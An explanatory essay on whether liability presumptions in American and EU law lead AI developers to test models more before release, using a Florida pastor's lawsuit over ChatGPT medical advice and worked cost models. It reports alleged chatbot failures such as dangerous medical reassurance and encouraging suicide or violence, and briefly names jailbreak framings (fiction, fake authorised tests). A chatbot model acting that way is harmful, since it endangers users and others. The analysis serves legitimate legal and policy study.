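# Do liability presumptions lead AI developers to test more before release?

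## Who must prove what when an AI product causes harm

Liability law determines when a company must pay a person injured by its product. For injuries involving artificial intelligence (AI), the rules come mostly from tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The injured person normally has the burden of proof, which means they must convince the court of every fact the claim depends on or lose the case. A liability presumption moves part of that burden to the company. Lawmakers adopt presumptions to help victims, but also to influence companies that have not yet injured anyone. A developer that expects to pay for harm may look harder for dangers before it releases a system, though lawyers disagree about whether this happens.

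A current lawsuit shows the problem of proof. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a California state court. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegations that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often alongside spiritual guidance, and that he put off medical care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of failing to safeguard users who seek health advice. These claims are unproven. Such a plaintiff has the chatbot conversations and the hospital records, but the developer holds the results of any pre-release tests on medical questions, and the conversations alone do not show whether it ran any.

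### Negligence

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. To win a negligence claim, the pastor would have to prove that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, that it breached the duty by acting less carefully than a reasonable developer would have, and that the breach caused his injury. Duty is easy to prove when the injury is bodily. For purely financial loss or emotional distress, negligence law imposes a duty only in narrow circumstances, so a customer whom an AI sales agent defrauds may have no claim. Breach is harder to prove because it depends on what the developer did before release, including whether it tested the model on medical questions, what it found,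 and who decided to go ahead.

To establish causation, the pastor must show that OpenAI's carelessness led to the embolism, not just that the chatbot's advice did. Suppose he proves that a reasonable developer would have tested the model for longer. He must then prove that longer testing would have led OpenAI to find the flaw and either hold the model back or add a safeguard. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil regards this as a serious obstacle because models are too opaque for anyone to trace a harmful answer back to a missing test. Weil argues for strict liability partly for this reason.

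Ramakrishnan replies that courts have faced this difficulty before and have relaxed the proof they require. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, some courts let the jury assume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further and said that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This is a good but incomplete answer to Weil, because plaintiffs tend to get this leniency by making a strong case on breach, which again requires the developer's records.

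### Strict liability and the kinds of defect

Strict liability does not depend on carelessness. The classic American statement of the rule for products is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of the law. The American Law Institute endorsed the section in 1965, and it makes the seller of a dangerously defective product liable even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". The vast majority of states have adopted it, according to the open casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, published by CALI. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Sharkey (2024), gives three reasons why courts favoured the rule. Manufacturers were in the best position to test products and track mishaps, they could spread the cost of injuries through insurance or prices, and victims struggled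 to prove what had gone wrong on the manufacturer's assembly line.

The plaintiff must still prove a defect. A newer Restatement, from 1998, sorts defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline fracture that makes one bottle explode. The idea fits chatbots badly, because a harmful tendency in a model usually runs through the whole product line.
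- A design defect lies in the blueprint itself. Under the 1998 text, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Most courts apply some form of risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs the design's benefits against its dangers, and do not always insist on the alternative. For a medical chatbot, the alternative might be a version that sends anyone who describes urgent symptoms to a doctor.
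- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

Strict liability claims about design and warnings are therefore less strict than the name suggests. They depend on what the maker could foresee and what it could reasonably have done instead, much as negligence claims do. This makes testing relevant to them too. Sharkey quotes a court that held manufacturers to a duty to test adequately, as part of determining whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks.

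American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product". They have traditionally excluded services from strict liability, and no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Sharkey would count mass-market chatbots as products, since the same code reaches everyone and can do harm on a huge scale, while a system tuned to one law firm's work looks more like a service. Plaintiffs can allege product liability and negligence together, as three suits against OpenAI did in October 2026, according to Gibson's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

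### Burdens and presumptions

A Texas case about a pickup truck shows how much the burden of proof can matter. In June 1999 Tiburicio Ledesma crashed a nearly new Ford into two parked cars, and the truck's rear axle assembly came apart. Ledesma said a defect had broken the axle loose and caused the crash, while Ford said the crash had broken it loose. The jury believed Ledesma and awarded $215,380, but in 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that it must find a departure from Ford's specifications or planned output. A malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect in Texas. The opinion, reproduced in CALI's casebook, explains that the plaintiff has to identify a specific defect by competent evidence and rule out other causes. Ledesma could at least have an expert examine the broken axle. Under the same rule, a chatbot user would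 have to find the specific flaw in a vast array of numbers that even the system's builders largely cannot interpret.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the jury to consider a fact. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury of that fact, which in civil cases usually means showing that it is more likely true than not. Under a rebuttable presumption, once the plaintiff proves certain basic facts, the court treats a further fact as proved unless the defendant rebuts it. This can shift one or both burdens to the defendant.

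In the pastor's case, a presumption might treat the developer as careless if its chatbot gave plainly dangerous medical advice. *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* sets the default for American federal courts. The developer must produce evidence of care or lose the point, but if it does produce that evidence, the plaintiff still has to persuade the jury. The Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* takes the same approach. A stronger presumption would also shift the burden of persuasion, so the developer would lose if the jury found the evidence evenly balanced. Courts also have a weaker option, the permissive inference, which allows but does not require a jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself.

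Ramakrishnan proposes a similar doctrine for AI, called "behavioral malfunction," under which a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could reach the jury without expert testimony or other evidence of breach. A bolder version would make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects that in the most egregious cases, plaintiffs could find evidence of negligence anyway through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. But the search costs money and adds uncertainty, which lowers settlements and may deter some plaintiffs from suing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026, also leaves the initial burden on the injured person and adds rebuttable presumptions.

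Which fact the court presumes matters to a developer deciding how much to test. If the court presumes carelessness, the developer can use records of thorough testing to rebut it directly. If the court presumes a defect, those records aren't enough on their own, because a carefully tested product can still be unsafe. The developer then needs good test results or a separate excuse, such as the state-of-the-art defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

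### What developers test before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Before releasing one, its developer typically runs capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software or guiding a novice through dangerous laboratory work. Propensity evaluations measure how often the model behaves badly, for example by encouraging a suicidal user. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to defeat the model's safeguards, for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction or claiming to be running an authorised safety test. Some developers also let outsiders test their models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although breaking the best-protected models now takes more time and more sophisticated attacks.

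The developer then uses the test results to decide whether to release the model, retrain it, add safeguards, delay, or limit who gets access. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back a model from the public because of its ability to attack computer systems, and gave it first to selected organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure. Results can change between models. In February 2025 OpenAI reported from its biological evaluations that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of its models had reached that point.

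Ramakrishnan notes that most of developers' published evaluation work concerns catastrophic risks in cybersecurity, biology and model autonomy. Developers committed later to testing for child safety and mental health. Someone who relied on bad medical advice may therefore find little in a developer's published results that is relevant to their claim.

Even developers who test in good faith will miss things. A little extra training, or more software built around a model, can considerably improve its performance on a task, and the most effective ways to draw out a dangerous ability may become clear only after release. Developers who have all tested their models can therefore know very different amounts about them.

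### What "more testing" means

Debates about liability often treat three outcomes as one: how much a developer tests (the number of evaluations, the staff time, the weeks before launch), how rigorous and independent the tests are, and whether the developer records the results and discloses them to outsiders. One can improve while another stays the same or gets worse. A company might double its number of evaluations by adding easy ones, hire outside experts but give them too little time, or test a model thoroughly but leave the worst findings unrecorded.

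The rules of proof can also affect how much regulators and the public learn about a developer's conduct. When a plaintiff must prove carelessness, the plaintiff's lawyers have a reason to investigate the developer's procedures and internal deliberations. If a presumption spares them that work, less may come out. Ramakrishnan takes this concern seriously but doubts that the loss would be large, because evidence of serious misconduct still increases what juries award. Lawyers in several suits against OpenAI already allege that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

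Researchers can seldom observe testing directly, so most empirical studies of liability measure indirect signs of it, namely patents, product launches or accidents. A patent on a safer device doesn't show how well the inventor tested it. A company may cancel a launch because tests revealed a danger, or because lawyers vetoed the product before anyone tested it. Accidents can fall because a company tested more, but also because it sold less or its customers grew more careful. A study can therefore show that liability changed what companies sold without showing that they tested more.

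### Two opposing predictions

Sharkey sets out the optimistic prediction that a company expecting to pay for injuries will test adequately before launch and add precautions until a further one would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Lawsuits also bring out information after launch. The model is prescription drugs. Companies run clinical trials for the regulator, but new dangers emerge once a larger and more varied population takes the drug, and the prospect of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for them. On this view, an AI developer that has red-teamed a model and filed the paperwork still cannot ignore what happens once the public uses it.

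Ramakrishnan predicts that a narrowly self-interested developer may prefer not to run a test, or not to follow up a worrying result, because a test that reveals a danger creates a document. A plaintiff's lawyer can use that document to show both that the product was capable of causing the injury and that the company knew. Knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish serious misconduct. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive to avoid testing, but regulators can demand tests or reports from them. AI developers in the United States face much weaker oversight of that kind, so they are under less pressure to test.

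Both predictions rest on reasoning about incentives and on experience with other products, not on counts of the tests AI developers have run. Ramakrishnan allows that exposure to tort suits may be part of why much of the AI industry takes some risks seriously, and that a company can offer its diligence as proof of reasonable care. Both predictions could be true, since a developer could well test more for the failures it knows how to fix and avoid looking for those it doesn't. Presumptions strengthen both pressures because they make the developer more likely to owe damages and leave it relying on its own test files to avoid them.

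## Presumptions of defect and causation in European and American law

The pastor's claim would proceed differently in Europe. Suppose a patient in Germany describes chest pain to a chatbot, follows its advice to wait, and suffers a pulmonary embolism. If the chatbot is new enough, the court will apply the German law that implements the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Liability under the directive is strict, but Article 10(1) requires the patient to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. The rest of Article 10 sets out when the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both.

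The new EU directive's presumptions apply only to products that the developer first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith's briefing *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no such presumptions. An old chatbot can come under the new rules if its developer substantially modifies it, such as through a major update.

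The directive applies to companies only through national law, which each member state has to adopt by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted three states that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). By 4 December, at least four of the 27 states had adopted laws. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private developer, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

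### Software as a product

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but Article 4(1) of the EU Product Liability Directive defines it as one. According to the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), this holds whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI system's provider counts as its manufacturer. A free chatbot counts as a product if a company supplies it in the course of business. Open-source software is exempt only if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity.

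The developer's best argument at this stage is probably that the patient was harmed by information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The patient would reply that the newspaper only carried a columnist's advice, whereas the chatbot's software generated its own. The patient's position looks stronger, since the recitals hold a manufacturer responsible for a product designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. Courts have not yet decided the point.

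Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. If a chatbot is unsafe, a notice that it is not a doctor does not change that, and under Article 15 the developer cannot exclude liability in its terms of service.

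### The order to disclose evidence

The patient's lawyer will want the developer's test results. Under Article 9(1) of the European Union's directive, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The conversation and the hospital records may be enough to meet that standard. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets, for example by letting the developer redact documents. It can also require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form. The developer can request disclosure too, perhaps of the patient's full chat history.

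Disclosure is a large change in countries where litigants traditionally saw little of each other's files. Reed Smith advises companies to find out where they keep their testing records and to review how long they retain documents. The firm also warns that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure. A developer that follows this advice has reason to keep its test records in order, but also to watch what its staff write in them.

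Article 9 does not oblige a developer to run a test it skipped. The recitals let courts demand new documents, but only ones that compile or classify existing evidence. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Denmark's draft law expressly allows such orders, while Finland's lets courts decide only how a party presents what it already has, and rules out fines for disobedience. A developer that never tested its model on urgent symptoms can truthfully answer that it has no results to disclose, but it will lack those results if it later has to rebut a presumption.

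### The presumptions in Article 10

| Provision | What the claimant must show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| Article 10(2)(b) | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage, in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
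| Article 10(3) | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect, the causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these the claimant has shown to be likely |

Under Article 10(5), the developer can rebut any of these presumptions. None of them is a presumption of carelessness, so test records help the developer only if they provide evidence about the product or how the injury happened.

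If the developer withholds its results, the patient still has to prove the damage and the causal link, but the developer would have to show without the withheld records that the model was safe. It could perhaps use an outside evaluator's findings, though a judge may well distrust selective evidence. Deleted records are a harder case because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the directive does not settle whether a company that erased its results before anyone sued has failed to disclose them.

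**Obvious malfunction.** The European Union's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, where nobody could seriously dispute the defect. A chatbot that urges a suicidal user to end their life is almost as clear a case. Bad medical advice fits less well because it can look sensible to anyone but a doctor. The claimant must also prove that the malfunction caused the damage, because this presumption covers only the defect.

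The developer could use red-teaming records to argue that the user had to defeat the safeguards in an unforeseeable way. It could also replay the conversation many times on a saved copy of the model. If the model sent the patient to a doctor in 999 of 1,000 replays, the developer could cite the result as evidence that the model is usually safe, and the patient could cite it as evidence that the model fails once in 1,000 conversations. The court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect a lower failure rate.

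Courts should judge whether damage is typical of a defect mainly from similar cases, but there are few so far for AI. Still, delayed treatment is a natural result of false reassurance. Pre-release tests show little about why one patient stayed at home, so to dispute causation the developer would rely more on the medical file and the rest of the chat. It could also rerun the conversation on a version without the defect. If that version gave the same advice, the defect probably did not cause the harm. Article 10(3) applies once the claimant has "established" a defect, and it is unclear whether a presumed defect counts as established.

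The presumption for excessive difficulty is probably the most important one for AI. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue, but not prove, that showing a defect or causal link is excessively difficult. The claimant must then show that the defect or causal link is likely, whereas national law often demands a high degree of probability. This is a substantial concession in Germany, where judges normally need to be fully convinced, but it may help little in Ireland, where a claimant already wins by showing that a fact is more likely than not. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for the difficulty required, which may conflict with the directive.

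A developer can respond to the presumption in two ways. It can present test results showing that the alleged defect is unlikely. Or it can disclose records so complete and clear that the patient's expert could prove a valid claim in the ordinary way, and argue that the case is therefore not too difficult to prove. The second response suits a developer whose tests went well, since records of bad results would give the patient evidence of a defect.

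### Breach of safety requirements and the AI Act

Article 10(2)(b) comes closest to a rule about testing, because safety laws often require tests. It covers only breaches of mandatory requirements, so a developer's breach of its own published safety policy does not count. The developer can use compliance tests to dispute the breach, or concede the breach and show that the product was safe anyway.

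The obvious source of such requirements is the EU's AI Act of 2024. It requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against metrics set by the providers in advance, and to build in automatic logging. The recitals to the EU's liability directive give missing logs as an example of a breach that triggers the presumption. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or emergency triage, and the later date to AI built into products with their own EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

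The new liability rules will therefore apply for about a year, and for some products about 20 months, before a claimant can point to a breach of these duties. This gap may last longer for individual systems, because the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A system launched in early 2027 might never have to meet the testing requirements.

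The loss is limited, partly because hiring and credit-scoring systems mostly cause financial harm or discrimination, which the liability directive does not compensate on their own. It covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. Other mandatory safety laws, including those on medical devices, still apply. The German patient's general-purpose chatbot would probably not be a high-risk system anyway.

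That chatbot's developer may have different duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It is doubtful that skipping this work would trigger the liability presumption, because Article 10(2)(b) requires the product itself to be noncompliant, while Article 55 places duties on the developer. A claimant could argue that a model released without a required safety evaluation is noncompliant, just as a toy released without its required safety test would be.

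A bigger obstacle is that the requirement must be intended to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered, and systemic risks are large-scale ones, such as help with biological weapons. Someone injured in an attack that a model helped to prepare would have a fair argument if the developer had skipped the relevant adversarial tests. A patient harmed by one piece of bad advice would have a weak argument, unless perhaps the same flaw endangered many users. Even then, the patient would have to find out that the developer had skipped the evaluation. Without the presumption, Article 7 still lets the court consider relevant safety requirements when it decides whether the product is defective.

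### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt more directly with developers' conduct. It covered fault-based claims, which are closer to American negligence claims. The claimant would have had to prove that the developer breached a duty of care meant to prevent the harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and that the output caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output.

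This would have partly addressed Weil's concern that nobody can trace a harmful answer back to a missing test. The patient would have had to show that the developer should have tested the chatbot on urgent symptoms and did not, but not what the test would have changed. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also contained a presumption of fault. If a developer disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk system, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

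A developer with thorough test records could have defeated such a claim at the first step by showing that it met its duty. Under the product liability directive, diligence does not defeat a claim in this way. However, the AI proposal would have left patients to prove fault, which is often the hardest part of a claim, and would have made the least difference to a developer whose careful testing missed the flaw.

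The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules made a further law unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the file, objected that companies and victims would face a patchwork of national fault rules. Claims outside the product directive, including most discrimination claims, still fall under these differing national rules.

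### Malfunction as evidence in American law

American courts have long let juries infer negligence from an accident itself. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", goes back to an English case of 1863 in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. Barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, so the victim did not need to prove exactly what had gone wrong. In one version of the doctrine, the plaintiff shows that something under the defendant's exclusive control caused the injury. In another, the plaintiff shows that such accidents ordinarily result from negligence by people in the defendant's position. Ramakrishnan considers the second version better suited to AI, because a careful developer can have as much control over a model as a careless one.

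The malfunction doctrine applies the same reasoning to defects. The 1998 Restatement gives the example of a new car whose seat suddenly collapses while the driver waits at a red light. The driver does not have to identify the broken part, and only has to show that such a collapse ordinarily results from a defect and that other causes do not fully explain this one. Many states accept the doctrine, but Texas is much more reluctant, as Ledesma's broken-axle case shows. In most states the doctrine works as a permissive inference.

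Ramakrishnan's "behavioral malfunction" rule would bring this idea back into negligence law and use the model's behaviour as evidence of the developer's carelessness. Under one candidate definition, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it. Under the other, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its user or of other people. A chatbot that encourages suicide would meet either definition. An American in the German patient's position would have to rely on the second and persuade the court that people clearly expect a chatbot to recognise a medical emergency.

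The justification for the rule depends on testing. Ramakrishnan reasons that if a model fails egregiously, the developer probably either neglected a precaution that would have detected the tendency or knew about it and released the model anyway. This reasoning is convincing for behaviour that a competent tester would look for, such as encouraging suicide, but less so for failures that appear only after long conversations or in unusual circumstances, which good testing can miss.

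A second argument for the malfunction rule is that plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many outside specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. The rule would spare plaintiffs this search, while the developer could still respond with its test records. Ramakrishnan notes that a company's general counsel could then tell management that following or exceeding best practice in testing offers some protection. General counsel cannot make that argument under strict liability.

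### The "perfection tax"

In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, the law professor Geistfeld (2026) warns that a malfunction rule can punish developers for trying to make their systems safer. He criticizes the 1998 Restatement, which defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. That definition works for an airbag, which the manufacturer intends to open when certain physical triggers occur. If a passenger is hurt and the triggers never occurred, the airbag has still done what the manufacturer intended. But AI developers tend to write safety measures as goals, such as filtering out harmful content. Every harmful message that gets through is then a departure from the developer's intention, even if the filter is very good and the failure was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax".

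Under this definition, a developer might be better off without a filter. If it never set out to block harmful medical advice, such advice would not depart from its intentions. The developer would also have less reason to test for failures it never set out to prevent.

Geistfeld proposes returning to the original meaning of section 402A of the 1965 Restatement and asking whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect a filter to catch everything, so an isolated failure would not automatically be a malfunction. To write that warning, a developer has to know roughly how often and in what circumstances its safeguards fail, which gives it a reason to test them. But warnings do little for people who never see them, such as someone attacked by a user whom a chatbot encouraged to commit violence. European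 courts would also give a warning less weight, because under the European Union's directive a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product non-defective.

The objection is weaker against Ramakrishnan's rule, which defines a malfunction by what the model does, not by what its developer intended. A chatbot that encourages suicide has malfunctioned whether or not it has a filter, so leaving the filter out would not protect the developer, and adding one would make the failure rarer. Even after a failure, the developer could escape liability by persuading the jury that it had built and tested the filter with reasonable care. Some disincentive to add safeguards could remain under the second definition, because a company that advertises its safeguards may create the expectations that a plaintiff later accuses it of violating. That would be a reason to describe safeguards modestly and to test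 them before making claims about them.

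## When the threat of damages makes testing pay

Disclosure orders, presumptions and malfunction rules make injured people more likely to win. Whether a developer responds by testing more depends on what a test costs and how much the developer can expect it to save in damages. Economists usually assume that a company making this choice picks the option with the lowest total expected cost.

In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), an accident would cost its victims 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if the injurer takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and cuts it to 8%. The cost of care plus the expected losses comes to 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best for society. An injurer that never pays damages takes no care. Under strict liability, it pays for every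 loss it causes, so it bears these same totals and chooses moderate care.

The example assumes that the injurer is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 10% chance of paying $100,000 the same as a certain $10,000 bill. It also assumes that the injurer knows the odds. AI developers often do not, and they test partly to learn them.

### Testing as a purchase of information

Testing makes a model safer only by changing the developer's decisions, such as whether to add a safeguard or delay the launch. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, stress that the information has to arrive before the developer makes those decisions. A developer has no safety reason to run evaluations if it would release its model on the same day whatever they found.

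*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) finds that strict liability leads a company to buy the socially right amount of information about its risks. *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell 1992) reaches the same result for legal advice, which resembles a test because the company pays to learn the consequences of a decision before making it. As with care, a company that pays for both the test and all the harm gains from a test exactly when society does. Some tests cost more than they save, so the right amount of testing is less than the most possible.

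### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A test that reliably finds the flaw costs $2 million. If the developer finds the flaw, it can spend $20 million on a fix that cuts the harm to $30 million. Let q be the chance that the victims win full compensation.

If the developer doesn't test, it expects to pay 10q, which is a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, multiplied by q, the chance of losing in court. If it tests, it pays 2 for the test, an expected 2 for the fix (10% of 20) and an expected 3q in damages for the remaining harm, or 4 + 3q in all. Testing is cheaper only if q exceeds about 0.57.

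| Chance that victims win (q) | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 4.9 | Don't test |
| 0.57 | 5.7 | 5.7 | Equal |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 6.1 | Test |
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.0 | Test |

A presumption that raises q from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore leads the developer to test. A presumption that raises it from 0.3 to 0.5 makes victims better off but doesn't change testing. The same is true of one that raises it from 0.7 to 0.9, because the developer would have tested anyway.

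In general, testing pays when p × [q × (H − R) − F] is greater than T, where p is the chance of a flaw, H the harm without a fix, R the harm that remains after one, F the cost of the fix and T the cost of the test. A cheaper fix makes testing more attractive. A developer has little reason to look for a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, unless it would be willing to cancel the launch.

When q is 0.3, the developer would fix the flaw if someone pointed it out, because fixing it costs 20 and leaves 9 in expected damages, while doing nothing leaves 30. But it won't pay 2 to test for the flaw. The same is true for any q between about 0.29 and 0.57. In that range, free testing by an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute could prompt fixes that the threat of damages alone would not.

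Society's expected loss is 10 without the test and 7 with it, the same as the developer's costs when q is 1. The test is worth up to 5 to society but only 2.9 to the developer when q is 0.7. If it cost 4 instead of 2, the developer would skip it even with the presumption, although society would benefit from it.

The presumption may also lead the developer to test less rigorously than society would want. Suppose the developer could instead run a quick test that costs 0.5 but finds the flaw only half the time. When q is 0.7, the developer's expected total is 6.05 with the quick test, slightly below the 6.1 with the thorough test. If victims always won, the thorough test would be clearly better, with a total of 7 rather than 8. A moderate presumption can thus lead a developer that would otherwise run no test to run a weak one.

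### The assumptions behind the result

The claim that strict liability leads to the right amount of testing assumes that the company is risk-neutral and can pay the full damages, that victims sue, and that courts identify the harms the company causes and award their true cost. If any of these conditions fails, the amount of testing can rise or fall. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show, for example, that a company that dislikes risk may prefer to stay uninformed if it can buy liability insurance. The claim also assumes that running a test does not increase the damages a developer pays, but test records can increase them.

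Developers also have reasons to test besides liability. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) begins with an idealised market in which customers can see how much care the seller has taken. Customers then pay less for a riskier product, so the seller takes the right amount of care even if nobody can sue, and lawsuits only add legal costs. Markets for AI are far from this ideal. Users of a medical chatbot can't see how thoroughly its developer tested it, and many potential victims, such as someone attacked with a model's help, aren't customers at all.

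Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off by raising their insurance costs, even though it could make AI safer because negligence is hard to prove.

### Negligence

Under negligence, how much a developer tests depends on what the court asks. Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence can give companies too strong an incentive to acquire information, because a company that takes due care owes nothing, even for the accidents that due care does not prevent. In the worked example, harm of 30 remains after the fix. The developer pays for that harm under strict liability, but the victims bear it under negligence, so testing under negligence saves the developer more than it saves society.

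Shavell's 1992 article compares several versions of the negligence rule and concludes that whether the company acquires the right amount of information depends on the rule's details. The table applies this idea to the worked example, assuming that courts make no mistakes and that victims win whenever the law entitles them to.

| What makes the developer liable | Most it would pay for the test |
|---|---|
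| Any harm the flaw causes (strict liability) | 5 |
| Failing to fix the flaw, whether or not it knew of it | 8 |
| Failing to fix a flaw it knew of | 0 |
| Failing to run a test that was worth its cost to society, or to fix what it found | 5 |

If a court asks only whether the developer left a serious flaw in place, the developer would pay up to 8 for the test, because testing and fixing replaces expected damages of 10 with an expected repair cost of 2. It would therefore run a test costing 6, even though the test would leave society worse off. If the court instead asks whether the developer ignored a flaw it knew about, the developer can avoid liability by not testing.

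The last version gives the right result because the court considers whether a reasonable developer would have run the test. But to decide that, the court has to work out what the test would have cost, how likely it was to find something and what the developer could then have done. This is close to the causation problem in the Florida pastor's case, where he would have to show what longer testing would have changed. Under strict liability, the court has less to work out because the developer makes these calculations itself.

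In practice, developers can't be sure in advance what standard of care a court will set. Daughety and Reinganum note that negligence with an uncertain standard works much like strict liability under which victims sometimes go uncompensated. The worked example, in which victims win with probability q, is therefore a reasonable first approximation of negligence too.

Kaplow and Shavell find that companies buy too much legal advice when it helps them anticipate courts' mistakes, under both strict liability and negligence. The same probably holds for evaluations that a developer runs because juries overrate them, since these evaluations lower its expected damages without preventing any harm.

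### How the burden of proof changes the odds

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Suppose a flaw injures ten people. Three have clear evidence against the developer, three face evidence that wrongly favors the developer, and for the other four, neither side can prove its case. If the victims bear the burden, only the first three win and q is 0.3, but if the developer bears it, the last four win too and q is 0.7.

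If only one case in ten were unclear, the shift would be much smaller, perhaps from 0.45 to 0.55, and the developer in the example still wouldn't test. The default presumption in American federal courts also has less effect than fully shifting the burden of proof, because it leaves the burden of persuasion on the victim. Predicting how a presumption would affect testing therefore requires knowing how many claims fail for lack of proof.

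That share may be large for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI's complexity can stop victims from proving negligence. The developer's expected damages are then low because its model is hard to understand, whether or not the model is safe. A presumption can correct this, but it also makes the developer pay in some cases where its model did no harm. If those payments are the same whether or not the developer tests, they give it no further reason to test and may lead it to withhold a useful model.

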